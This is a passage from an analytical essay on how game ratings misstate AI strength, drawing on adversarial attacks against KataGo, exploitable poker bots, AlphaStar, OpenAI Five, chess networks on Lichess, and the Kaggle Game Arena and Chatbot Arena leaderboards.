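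Timbers and colleagues first tried their method on small games where the best response can be computed exactly. Against moderately good strategies, the trained adversary achieved about 95% or more of what the exact best response would. They then tested the method on two versions of AlphaZero in Go, each examining 800 positions per move. One version learned to judge positions from the final results of games, as in DeepMind's original design, and the other from the network's own estimates 25 moves later.

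The modified version won 77% of its games against the original, a lead of 207 rating points. But the adversary won about 40% of its games against the modified version and only about 20% against the original. A developer who chose between the two versions based on their games against each other would have picked the one that lost more often to the adversary.

The later part of the experiment weakens this comparison. The researchers trained the adversary in stages against AlphaZero with 1, 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and then 800 simulations per move, and its score rose to around 90%. The earlier scores therefore fell well short of what an adversary could achieve, so comparing them can't show which program is more exploitable. AlphaZero's strength was also uncertain, with Wang and colleagues' three estimates for this replica ranging from the top 300 to just below the best human.

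### Poker programs that would do better to fold

The gap between average and worst-case results is even wider in poker. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, where the entrants play one another. The matches among the top three programs of 2016 were very close, all decided by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

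The testing method, called local best response, has access to the poker program's strategy but not its cards. It starts by treating all possible hands as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it calculates how probable that action would have been with each hand and updates the odds. It then picks the bet that would earn the most if both sides only checked or called from there on. This way of playing is crude but legal, so its winnings are a lower bound on those of a true best response.

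| Program | Loss per hand to the best version of the test, in big blinds |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4.79 |
| Slumbot, second in 2016 | 4.02 |
| Act1, third in 2016 | 3.30 |
| Folding every hand | 0.75 |

Each program would have lost less than a quarter as much if it had folded every hand immediately. The ranking also changed. Act1 was the least exploitable program in the test, but it had lost to Slumbot in the competition. These programs are a decade old and later ones beat professionals, so the figures don't measure how exploitable current poker programs are. But they show that a close, high-level competition can reveal very little about worst-case performance.

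Another program's measured weakness depended heavily on what the tester tried. The program tracked its cards exactly but considered only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. It was close to perfect within those options, since a full best response limited to them could win only 0.09 big blinds per hand against it. The local method lost 0.54 per hand with the same four actions. It won 2.40 when Lisý and Bowling allowed it 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, so the program's main weakness was against bets its designers had not considered.

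### Three definitions of robustness

In Go, exploitability is a poor way to compare programs because the game contains no luck. If a program always makes the same move in the same position, an opponent who knows all its moves can beat it either every time or never, so its exploitability is either the maximum or zero. Real programs vary their moves somewhat, but nearly all of them, along with every human player, may still be close to the maximum. They differ in how hard the winning line is to find and how bad the losing mistake is.

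Timbers and colleagues compared two strategies in a tiny poker game. Always folding and a rough approximation of perfect play had almost the same exploitability, 1.00 and 1.01 in the game's units, but an adversary took longer to learn how to beat the approximation.

Tseng and colleagues, in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, built this difficulty into their definitions. They use three:

- A program is human-robust if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not commit.
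- It has high training-compute robustness if training an adversary that beats it takes a large amount of computation.
- It has high inference-compute robustness if it can efficiently overcome its weaknesses by computing for longer during a game.

A program could satisfy one definition and fail another. An attack that took years of computation to find might still exploit a mistake any beginner would avoid, and one found with little computation might stop working once the program searched a little deeper.

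The team, which included several of the researchers behind the original attack, expected Go to be a good setting for achieving all three, for much the same reasons that KataGo had looked hard to exploit. Developers had also had no reason to guard against the cyclic attack before 2022, and simply training on it might have removed the weakness.

### Training KataGo on rings

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of the games KataGo played against itself to start from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. He added more positions as people playing online found other ways to set up the rings, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. About two months later, he reported in a comment on *Go has been un-solved* that the network's predictions for many of these positions had shifted dramatically and were still improving.

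A KataGo network from May 2023 won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against the original adversary without any search, according to the research project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The researchers then resumed training the adversary against that network, and its score recovered to 47% against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues did the same with the strongest network of December 2023, which had received more than twice as much of the special training. Another retrained cyclic adversary won 65% of its games against the network at 4,096 visits. To encourage exploration, they also trained a different adversary, starting from an early version of the original one that had not yet learned to attack rings. It found what they call the gift attack and won 91% of its games against the network at 512 visits. They estimate that the network is already superhuman at 64 visits. Training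 the new adversary took 6% of the computation used to train its victim.

The gift attack exploits a rule called superko, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary arranges stones so that KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo plays as if it could then take one stone back, but that move is illegal because it would recreate an earlier position. A group of the adversary's stones that had been effectively captured then survives, and KataGo loses the surrounding area. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. Even without the rule, the sacrifice would have gained KataGo nothing.

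In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. The researchers responded with an adversary that builds a larger, more elongated ring. It won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, which played at 65,536 visits. The December network was already superhuman at roughly a thousandth of that number.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The hand-written positions might have been too few and too similar, so Tseng and colleagues ran their own training, starting from the original KataGo network and cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the defender until it could handle the latest adversary, then trained the adversary until it beat the improved defender or used up its budget. While the defender trained, 18% of its games were against a frozen copy of the adversary, a far larger share than in KataGo's own training. The rest were against itself,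 so that it would not forget how to play normal Go.

Each defender quickly learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It usually kept its defences against all the earlier adversaries too. But defenders rarely won every game, even though the adversaries' strategy is hopeless against people. When the adversary trained in turn, it usually found another version of the ring that worked. The new rings differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them. Human players would find these differences subtle and would have no more trouble defending against one ring than another.

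The last adversary won 42% of its games against the final defender at 65,536 visits, after using 26% as much training computation as the defender. The team then trained another adversary that had never played against any of the intermediate defenders. Using less than 5% of the defender's training computation, it won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. This adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari (one move away from capture) while it stretches the ring.

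The defence did make attacks harder. The original adversary had kept improving rapidly against deeper searches, while the atari adversary and another new one stalled. But the final defender could still be led into blunders that a human would avoid, so it fails the test of human robustness.

### A different kind of network

Wu had offered two reasons for the weakness: convolutional networks pass information only between neighbouring points in each layer, and dangerous rings are rare in normal play. Tseng and colleagues tested the first by building a Go program on a vision transformer, a network in which every part of the board can exchange information with every other part in a single layer. They trained it from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. At 32,768 visits it won two of three games against professionals, and *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, places it just short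 of superhuman.

The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against this program at 512 visits, and after retraining it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

So convolution can't be the whole cause. The transformer had 16 layers, and Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper one would do better. They now suspect self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself gets little practice against strategies it wouldn't choose, and can settle on a way of judging groups that works in nearly all its own games. This fits the second half of Wu's explanation, but the nine-round experiment complicates the account. Rings appeared in a large share of that network's training games, and it still failed on slightly different ones.

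| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Cyclic, atari | 512 | 81% |
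| Defender after nine rounds | Cyclic, atari | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. Adversaries of this kind lose to amateurs, so all of these scores, even the 4%, are inconsistent with the ratings.

### Why more search doesn't cure the fault

A search corrects a network's error only if it reaches a position in which the network detects the danger. With rings, that position may be many moves ahead, and little directs the search toward it. The search's bonus for neglected moves is proportional to the network's probability but only to the square root of the number of visits, so a saving move with a probability of 0.1% needs 10,000 times as many visits to earn the same bonus as a move with a probability of 10%. The network also rates nearly every other move as winning, so those ratings don't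 prompt the search to try an alternative.

A commenter on *Beyond the Board* similarly suggested that the attacks place the collapse too many moves ahead for the network to detect. More visits let the search look further ahead, but the original adversary had already adapted to that by setting its trap earlier.

The scores allow a rough estimate of how much search is worth against each attack. Increasing the December 2023 network's search from 4,096 visits to 65,536, or four doublings, cut the cyclic adversary's score from 65% to 27%. That is a gain of about 280 rating points, or 70 per doubling. In ordinary games, a doubling of speed may be worth 150 to 250 points, according to KataGo's training site. Against the atari adversary, the final defender gained about 800 points in three doublings, which is at least as much per doubling as search normally brings. The benefit of extra search therefore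 varies by attack, and a program that defeats one attack by searching longer may still lose to another.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has continued to improve at ordinary Go. The project added a stronger network, trained with help from outside contributors, in April 2026, and released its first official version with transformer support in July. The new networks are described on the KataGo site as "stronger and more efficient than all the prior models". The project began using them in self-play in August, and by November the strongest confidently rated network was a transformer. The ratings are based on more than two million games, all between KataGo networks. According to the site, this might inflate the ratings slightly, and the games use a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects.

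There is less evidence about the weakness. The site reports no tests of these networks against newly trained adversaries, so the higher ratings don't show whether the cyclic attack still works. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained versions, indicates that work on blind spots continued through 2025. It also describes Go networks in general as weak in positions with very large groups or races to capture, both of which are central to the cyclic attack.

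That page also includes two networks that may be less robust than their strength in normal games suggests. Competitive users privately tuned one of them, FD3, in 2024. As of April 2025, it was probably as strong as the official networks in normal games, or slightly stronger, but it might lack later corrections for blind spots. The other, a small network released in September 2025, seems to have been optimised for direct matches against superhuman opponents. According to the page, it may be fragile and play badly when behind or in unfamiliar positions. Both kinds of tuning would raise a network's rating on a list based on normal games.

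The period from 2022 to May 2024 is therefore still the clearest case of strength rising while the weakness remained. The May 2024 network was stronger than the December 2023 one, which had been stronger than its predecessors, and new cyclic attacks beat both. It would be surprising if the change of network alone had solved the problem for the 2026 transformers, given what happened to the experimental transformer. Tseng and colleagues also cite a separate project in which a mixture of the two network types performed better on ring positions than a purely convolutional network but still made mistakes. But the new networks are much stronger than the experimental one, and KataGo has had years of training on rings, so a newly trained attack might need much more computation than before.

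### What a frozen program can't do

KataGo could not learn during the attacks. A professional who lost a large ring of stones to a beginner would work out why, probably after one game, and would not lose the next one the same way. Someone could reasonably argue that no human is ever tested like this, against an opponent who gets unlimited games while the player cannot learn from any of them.

This is a difference between people and programs, but it doesn't justify the rating. The rating describes the same frozen network, which will keep making the mistake for anyone who downloads it. When Wu and the researchers let KataGo learn, it overcame each attack and then lost to the next. However, the attacker always trained last in these experiments. In the nine-round training, the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defences, so a program that kept learning during an attack might stay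 ahead.

Tseng and colleagues suggest testing such defences. They also suggest training against a varied population of strategies, or using methods that aim directly at a perfect strategy, like the one behind the Stratego program DeepNash. Either could expose a program to strategies it would never meet in games against itself. If one of them produced a Go program that withstood newly trained adversaries, the weakness would look like a fault of one training method rather than a general limit on ratings.

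### The price of finding an attack

The adversaries also needed more practice games than any human opponent could play, and they could query KataGo's network for its likely replies, which a tournament opponent can't do. Timbers and colleagues accept that a worst case may be unrealistic when access is limited, and they let developers decide how much weight to give it.

But an attack has to be discovered only once. Pelrine needed only game records to learn the cyclic attack, and Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert could also reproduce attacks on the later KataGo networks and on the vision transformer. Keeping a program secret gives limited protection, since the cyclic attack also worked against Golaxy and FineArt, whose developers have not released their code. A rating based on games before November 2022 could therefore predict fairly well how opponents would fare at the time but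 poorly a few months later, even though the program had not changed.

### People have weaknesses too

If every imperfect player has a best response that beats it, so does the best human Go player. But nobody can hold a person's play fixed, query their choices millions of times and train an adversary on the answers. Such an experiment might find a bizarre strategy that beats the champion every time, so KataGo's defeats alone can't show that people are better in the worst case.

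In 2024 the KataGo project released a network that predicts the moves of human players at different ranks. A researcher could try the experiment on this imitation by training an adversary against it, but the result would be hard to interpret, because the adversary might exploit errors that human players would not make.

Humans still appear more robust, for two reasons. Opponents of strong players have had every reason to look for a trick against them, yet no known trick lets a beginner beat a professional in an even game. The cyclic attack also relies on a mistake that a novice can learn to avoid after a few minutes' explanation. The definition of human robustness is therefore useful here, because it requires only a judgement of whether a person would have made the program's losing move, without any attack on people. That judgement suits the claim that a program is "superhuman", because someone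 who hears that claim would not expect the program to lose in a way that a casual player could prevent.

### What the Elo formula was for

Arpad Elo designed his system to forecast results between competitors in a rated pool, not to guarantee worst-case performance. A defender of ratings can therefore accept every result in Go and poker and argue that people have misinterpreted the ratings.

That defence works if a rating only summarises past results. But the formula also gives an expected score for any two rated players, however rarely they meet. Its forecast for KataGo against the cyclic adversary was wrong by thousands of rating points, so the failure isn't only that people used the rating to judge worst-case strength.

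## Which opponents were played: human ladders and pools of machines

If one number per player predicts every result, any schedule of opponents eventually gives the same rating, but otherwise the schedule alone can determine the rating. For example, a hypothetical player might, like the adversary in Go, do well against a strong program and badly against people, scoring 97% against a program whose rating is fixed at 4500 and 20% against an amateur fixed at 1500. The player's fitted rating is the one at which the Elo formula reproduces its total score.

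If 10% of the games are against the program, the player's average score is 27.7%. Someone rated near the amateur would score almost nothing against the program, so in the fit the whole score must come from the games against the amateur. The fitted rating is therefore about 1360, which predicts a score of 31% in those games. If half the games are against the program, the average score rises to 58.5%. Beating the amateur every time would give an average of only 50%, so the fitted rating must also predict a score of 17% against the program, which requires a rating of about 4225.

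| Share of games against the program | Fitted rating | Predicted score against the program (actual: 97%) | Predicted score against the amateur (actual: 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1360 | 0% | 31% |
| 25% | 1520 | 0% | 52% |
| 44% | 2060 | 0% | 96% |
| 46% | 3900 | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 4225 | 17% | 100% |

The player is equally good in every row. Raising the program's share of the games from 44% to 46% adds about 1,800 points. Playing more games in the same proportions would only make each rating more precise.

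Few real players have results as contradictory as these, but the same effect occurs on a smaller scale whenever results aren't additive. A rating therefore reliably predicts results only against opponents like those it was calculated from. If the claim is about how a machine performs against people, the obvious remedy is to have it play people.

### AlphaStar on the StarCraft ladder

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe entering AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, on Battle.net, the game's official online system. Battle.net chose AlphaStar's opponents and maps as it does for human players. StarCraft players command one of three armies, called races, and AlphaStar had a separate agent for each. For each race, an intermediate version played 60 games and the final version played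 30 more.

The final agents reached ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835. All three were in Grandmaster, the highest of seven leagues. They ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 active players on the European server, so fewer than 200 people had higher ratings.

The researchers worked out the conditions with professional players and the game's publisher. AlphaStar could perform at most 22 actions in five seconds, viewed the map through a movable camera as people do, and reacted with a delay. It played on four of the seven maps then in use. Its opponents, like most players on the server, had agreed to take part in the experiment, but AlphaStar used anonymous accounts so that they wouldn't know when they were facing it.

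This is much better evidence than a chain of comparisons through other programs, but 30 games per race is a small sample. Under Battle.net's formula, 30 games against evenly matched opponents leave an uncertainty of about 250 points either way. A Battle.net point also represents a smaller difference in strength than an Elo point, since a lead of 568 points means an expected score of 84% on Battle.net and 96% under the Elo formula.

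The 99.8% figure is also a rank, not a record of games. A ladder pairs players with others near their own level, so AlphaStar's final agents did not play a cross-section of the 90,000 players. Their rating predicts that they would beat nearly all the lower-rated players, but most of those games were never played. The prediction is probably right for ordinary opponents, but the same prediction from KataGo's rating failed against a 17-kyu player.

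The need for anonymity affected how AlphaStar was tested. Vinyals and colleagues stopped testing the intermediate version while its rating was still rising, because its identity had become known after 50 games. For the final version, they spread the games over several accounts. They acknowledge that these conditions do not directly measure how far people could exploit AlphaStar "under repeated play".

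### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI did the opposite with OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI (2019) then announced that it would let anyone play against the program for a few days to find out "to what extent OpenAI Five is exploitable".

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. The game was slightly restricted, as teams chose from 17 of the 117 characters, called heroes, and could not use a few items that let one player control several units.

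The 99.4% win rate includes 3,140 games that the human teams abandoned. The researchers counted all of these as wins for OpenAI Five because it never quits. Teams often gave up when they were losing, but some left as soon as they disliked the choice of heroes. Without the abandoned games, the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%. Under the Elo formula, 99.4% corresponds to a lead of about 890 points over the average opponent, and 99.0% to a lead of about 800.

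Only 29 teams beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, it took 459 games before any team did. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten of the 42 games the bot lost. That leaves 32 wins for the other 28 teams, so at most four of them can have won more than once.

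ONE Esports reports that the team with ten wins won them in a row by consistently split-pushing, which means spreading out to attack several parts of the enemy base's defences while avoiding large fights. This fits Berner and colleagues' description of OpenAI Five's style, which relied heavily on large group battles. If every team had a 1% chance in every game, a run of ten wins would essentially never happen. This team had found a strategy that worked for it almost every time, yet its ten wins lowered OpenAI Five's overall win rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

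Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, saw the event as a success. He told GamesBeat that the Dota community had worked together to list the program's weaknesses, and that nobody had found the easy exploits that beat hand-programmed bots. Both accounts can be true, since split-pushing against a program that had just beaten the world champions takes a skilled team. The public games are a far better test of robustness than two games against OG, but they lasted only four days, and nobody trained an adversary against OpenAI Five, as researchers later did with KataGo.

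### When opponents come back

People who play a fixed program repeatedly can learn its habits, and then its old rating no longer reflects how it performs against them. OpenAI had seen this happen two years earlier with a bot that played one-on-one Dota 2. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the bot's results against professionals during one week of August 2017. The bot beat Arteezy, who was rated about 10,000 on the game's ladder, 10–0. The next day a newer version beat Sumail, the top one-on-one player, 6–0, and Sumail called it unbeatable.

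OpenAI then set the bot up at a live event and let visitors try to beat it by any means. In more than 1,000 games they found three kinds of exploit:

- Players lured the computer-controlled soldiers that march towards each base into chasing them around the map. With dozens of soldiers gone astray, the bot's tower eventually fell.
- They bought two items that made them much faster than the bot at the start, which allowed a quick first kill. One more kill won the game.
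- They hit the bot with several spells in quick succession before it had gained any strength. This took great skill, but several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed to kill the bot this way.

Those players were rated thousands of points below Arteezy, although the ratings come from Dota's usual team game and are only a rough guide to one-against-one play. A human-scale rating based on the bot's matches with professionals would have put it above every human player. The visitors had an advantage over the professionals because they made more attempts in total and had no interest in playing normally.

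OpenAI also improved the bot after a loss. The professional Pajkatt had won a game by buying an unusual item early, and OpenAI added that purchase to the bot's training. So a rating from early games may be too high after people have studied the program, or too low after its developers have updated it.

Chess players call the deliberate use of such weaknesses anti-computer play. Early chess programs calculated short sequences of captures and threats better than people, but planned poorly for the long term. Their opponents learned to block the position with pawns and manoeuvre slowly behind them. A program could therefore earn a lower rating against people who had prepared for it than against people who played it like any other opponent.

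People no longer have much chance against the best engines at even odds, so newer contests often give the engine a handicap. The *'AI chess' directory* lists a 2020 report titled *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*, in which the engine Komodo started without one of its knights. A handicap makes the score informative again, but the score then measures how well the program plays from a bad position against one person. Converting it into a rating for normal games requires another assumption.

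In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) put a chess network on Lichess and made it choose its first five moves partly at random to "prevent simple exploits via repeated play". The randomness stops an opponent from winning the same game twice, but not from exploiting a general weakness. The ring attack on KataGo, for example, works from many different openings.

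Whether a rating should count repeated play against the same people depends on what the rating is meant to show. A rating from anonymous games describes well how a program performs in a single tournament under a new name, where opponents don't know it. But a program that anyone can download or use online will meet the same people many times.

### One chess network, two ratings

Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to play chess without searching ahead and tested it on Lichess, once against people only and once against bots only. Its rating was 2895 against people and 2299 against bots, a difference of 596 points. Under the Elo formula, a player rated that far above an opponent should score 97%.

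On Lichess's scale for blitz, a fast form of chess, 2895 is grandmaster level, and it is the right figure for predicting results against people on that site. The network's rating among bots, 2299, may be lower because the network is better suited to human opponents, who get short of time and miss tactics. The two groups' ratings may also have drifted apart because people and bots seldom play each other, in which case 2299 represents a higher standard among bots than among people. The two ratings alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

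It also mattered which programs were chosen as opponents. Ruoss and colleagues ran their own tournament, in which each pair played 400 games, and set the scale so that their network's rating was 2299, the same as its rating against Lichess bots.

| Program | Tournament among the researchers' programs | Lichess, against bots | Lichess, against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2299 | 2299 | 2895 |
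| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 2713 | – |
| Lc0, with search | 2858 | 2620 | – |
| Lc0, position evaluation only | 2418 | 2318 | – |

Stockfish's rating is almost the same in the tournament and among Lichess bots, but Lc0 with search is rated 238 points lower on Lichess. Lc0 was 147 points ahead of this version of Stockfish in the tournament and 93 points behind it on Lichess. So a different pool can change which of two strong programs is rated higher, as well as the gap between them.

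Other researchers have used Lichess ratings to compare their programs with people, although the programs mostly played bots. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports a blitz rating of 1493 ± 61 for its model and describes this as better than 51% of Lichess players. The rating is based on 55 games, of which only 13%, or about seven, were against people. The 61-point error accounts for chance in the 55 games but not for the difference between ratings earned against people and against bots, which was ten times as large for Ruoss and colleagues' network.

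*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which examines how a chess network's choice of move develops from layer to layer, uses ratings more carefully. It put a bot for each layer on Lichess, where they played only other bots. Few weak bots were available, so the earliest layers played the same ones repeatedly, and many games were alike because the bots chose their moves deterministically after the opening. Such repeated games raise the game count but add little information. The pool is still good enough for the study's purpose, because it uses the ratings only to confirm an internal tournament's finding that later layers play better.

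Some pools are designed so that certain players never meet. Badanin's comparison of 20 chess players included many publicly available models, which played only a limited version of Stockfish and Badanin's own CHSM8 models, not each other. Their ratings therefore measure how well they do against those few opponents. When Badanin replaced ratings based only on games against Stockfish with a fit to all games, the CHSM8 models rose by about 115 points, and programs that were especially good against the limited Stockfish fell.

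### Kaggle's Game Arena

The largest current pool of game-playing language models is Game Arena, which has no human players and is run by the data-science platform Kaggle with Google DeepMind. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers 39 models and 147,015 episodes (single games, or in poker a long series of hands). The ten games include chess, checkers, poker, bargaining and a team word game.

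In each game, the weakest model gets a rating of 0. Gemini 4 Carbon's chess rating of 1648 means it is 1,648 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came last. It would match a human rating of 1648 only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a human rating of 0, far below that of a typical beginner.

An earlier report on the platform shows what a change of pool does. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, rated 11 models at chess from 40 games per pair. The weakest was then DeepSeek V3.2, which isn't in the later pool. Five of the models that appear in both have these chess ratings:

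| Model | Pool of 11 models | Pool of 39 models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 1215 | −82 |
| o3 | 1009 | 931 | −78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 831 | −102 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 542 | +17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 0 | −189 |

The five models' ratings changed by different amounts, from a gain of 17 points to a loss of 189, so more than the zero point moved. Some of this variation is chance, because the earlier ratings were uncertain by about 100 points either way. Kaggle also retested some models with new software for presenting the games. The order of the five models did not change.

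Chessdom gives the estimated human rating of OpenAI's o3 in Kaggle's 2025 chess exhibition as 1686, while the model's overall rating across the ten games is now 165. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also linked their chess scale to an outside one by having models play Stockfish at several skill levels. But they took Stockfish's ratings from CCRL, whose list is based on games between engines.

Kaggle now varies the number of games each pair of models plays. After each batch of results, a scheduler estimates the confidence that one model in a pair is better than the other, and it requests fewer games once that confidence passes 95%. Pairs within 40 points of each other played about 96% of their maximum number of games, while pairs at least 500 points apart played about 16%. This saves a lot of money, but it gives more weight to games between near-equals, which changes the ratings when results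 aren't additive.

Plomecka and colleagues checked the effect on an earlier chess tournament in which all 18 models had played each other equally often. They replayed it with the scheduler, which needed 1,462 of the 6,120 games and produced almost the same ranking (rank correlation 0.997). This is strong evidence that the scheduler preserves the models' order in chess, but a rank correlation doesn't show whether it preserves the distances between their ratings. They had no complete tournaments to run the same check on the other nine games.

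### One overall rating for ten games

Game Arena also computes an overall rating by fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to all ten games. Each game gets the same total weight, regardless of how many episodes the models played. The result resembles the opening example, with games in place of opponents.

In the first release, which covered 23 models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal overall ratings, 247 and 243. Ratings this close predict a nearly even score, but the two were far from even in most games. Claude Opus 5 won the match in every board game except chess, taking 54 of 68 games. GPT-5.6 Sol won at poker, by 118 to 82, and at bargaining. In the later release, the overall ratings are 248 for Claude Opus 5 and 222 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol is 442 points ahead at chess and Claude Opus 5 is 284 points ahead at checkers. A different selection of games could therefore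 put either model clearly ahead overall.

Because models are strong at different games, averaging over games also narrows the gaps between their ratings. The best and worst of the 39 models are only 346 points apart overall, which predicts that Gemini 4 Carbon would score 88% against GPT-6 Luna. At chess they are almost 1,200 points apart, which predicts a score of 99.9%.

Plomecka and colleagues write that their overall rating assumes one transitive strength can summarise performance across games, and that all their ratings depend on the models, games and episodes included. When they combined the results from these ten games in six other ways, the rankings remained similar, and each method kept at least four of the top five models.

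In poker, a model's rank can depend heavily on which other models are in the pool. In Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' tournament, ten models each played 20,000 hands against each of the others and were ranked by average winnings. Grok 4 came third although it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It placed that high because of large wins against weaker models, above all GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches. Without GPT-5 mini in the pool, Grok 4's average would almost certainly have been lower. GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin, but it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest chess player in that pool.

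Near-copies can have a similar effect, because several versions of one model multiply the weight of its particular strengths and weaknesses. The 39 models in the newer pool come from just four companies. (Some rating methods are designed to ignore such duplicates.)

### Arena: ratings from votes

Arena, originally called Chatbot Arena, is a separate project that compares language models using people's votes. A user enters a question without knowing which models will answer, receives two responses, and chooses the better one (Michigan Engineering, 2025). Each vote counts as a game between the two models.

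Arena first turned the votes into ratings with Elo's method. Michigan Engineering points out that this requires choosing how far each result moves a rating, and that the right setting for AI models isn't obvious. According to *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), Arena switched to a Bradley–Terry model because it was more stable. Arena treats a tie as one win and one loss for each side, which pulls the two ratings together. This is reasonable if a tie means the models are equally good, but two models that differ on hard questions will also tie when a question is so easy that both answer it perfectly.

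People judge answers in Arena but don't compete, so a model's score can't be compared with any person's ability, even though it looks like a chess rating. The score estimates how often Arena's users will prefer the model's answers to other models' answers on the questions those users ask. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues add that human judges apply inconsistent standards and tend to favour long or flattering answers. That tendency would be a flaw if the score measured correctness, but it is part of the user preference that the score estimates.

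*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined how models enter this pool. It found that Arena let some companies, most notably Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, test many versions privately and withdraw the results they didn't like. This selection favours lucky scores. If ten equally good versions are each rated with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 15 points too high. The published rating avoids this bias only if it comes entirely from new votes.

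The study also found that Arena showed some companies' models to users much more often than others. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all data. More votes make a rating more precise, and a company that receives more data can also use it to train models that suit Arena's voters. After the researchers asked about the differences, Arena committed to a consistent sampling rate in December 2024, but the researchers continued to see disparities.

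Their third concern was the removal of old models. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of one model beating another stays the same. If users' questions change over time, votes for retired and new models reflect different questions, but the fit treats them as comparable. Removing a model also removes indirect links between models that never met. Game Arena has the same difficulty, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues warn that retirements can break up the network of comparisons.

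*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) tested how much the top of the ranking depends on individual votes. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the researchers used an approximation to find the votes with the most influence on the order of two closely rated models. They then removed those votes and refitted the ratings to see whether the order changed. Removing a handful was enough to change which models ranked at the top.

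The finding is less serious than it sounds. A model with a five-point lead is expected to win 50.7% of the votes, or 507 of 1,000 direct comparisons. Removing 15 of those 507 votes would put the other model ahead, although the two are practically equal either way. The finding is a good reason not to make much of first place, but it doesn't show that removing a few votes could bring a model 200 points down the list to the top.

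### Forecasts within a stated pool

A rating that depends on its pool can still be valid for that pool. *Giraffe* (2015), a study of a chess program that taught itself to play, states as a basic property of Elo that ratings "are only comparable within the same pool of players". On this view, a rating of 1648 in Game Arena is a valid forecast of how a model will do at chess against the other 38 models under the same rules and software, but it is not valid as a human rating.

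The evidence supports this defence quite well. Tang and colleagues found that ordinary ratings predicted votes between language models about as accurately as a method that gives each player several numbers. When Game Arena's pool grew from 23 models to 39, none of the 15 models that Kaggle had left unchanged moved more than one place relative to the others.

Developers also need such ratings, because they can't hire professionals to test every version of a program. Berner and colleagues tracked OpenAI Five's progress with TrueSkill ratings from games against a fixed set of older agents. An agent that played at random had a rating of 0, and a lead of about 8.3 points meant winning 80% of games. They marked the ratings at which the program began to beat amateurs, professionals and the world champions, and described these marks as informal context.

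But even for this purpose, a pool has to contain the right opponents. Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of training AlphaStar. An agent that practised only against its latest version was rated 1519 against their test agents, and one that also practised against older versions was rated 1540, a negligible difference. Yet the first agent's win rate against its most difficult past version was 46%, compared with 71% for the second. The ratings hardly reflected that the first agent was forgetting how to beat its predecessors.

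OpenAI also trained Rerun, a successor to OpenAI Five, from scratch. Rerun eventually won more than 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG. It was clearly the stronger of the two within OpenAI's own pool of programs, but it never played the public, so nobody knows whether a team that split-pushed would have beaten it ten times in a row.

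## Human-scale ratings for language models in programming contests and chess

A rating can forecast results well and still mean something different for a machine than for a person. Premise 5 holds only if the tasks behind the rating test the same ability in both. Competitive programming is a good test case because AI developers often report how a language model would rank on Codeforces, a contest site with an Elo-like rating system.

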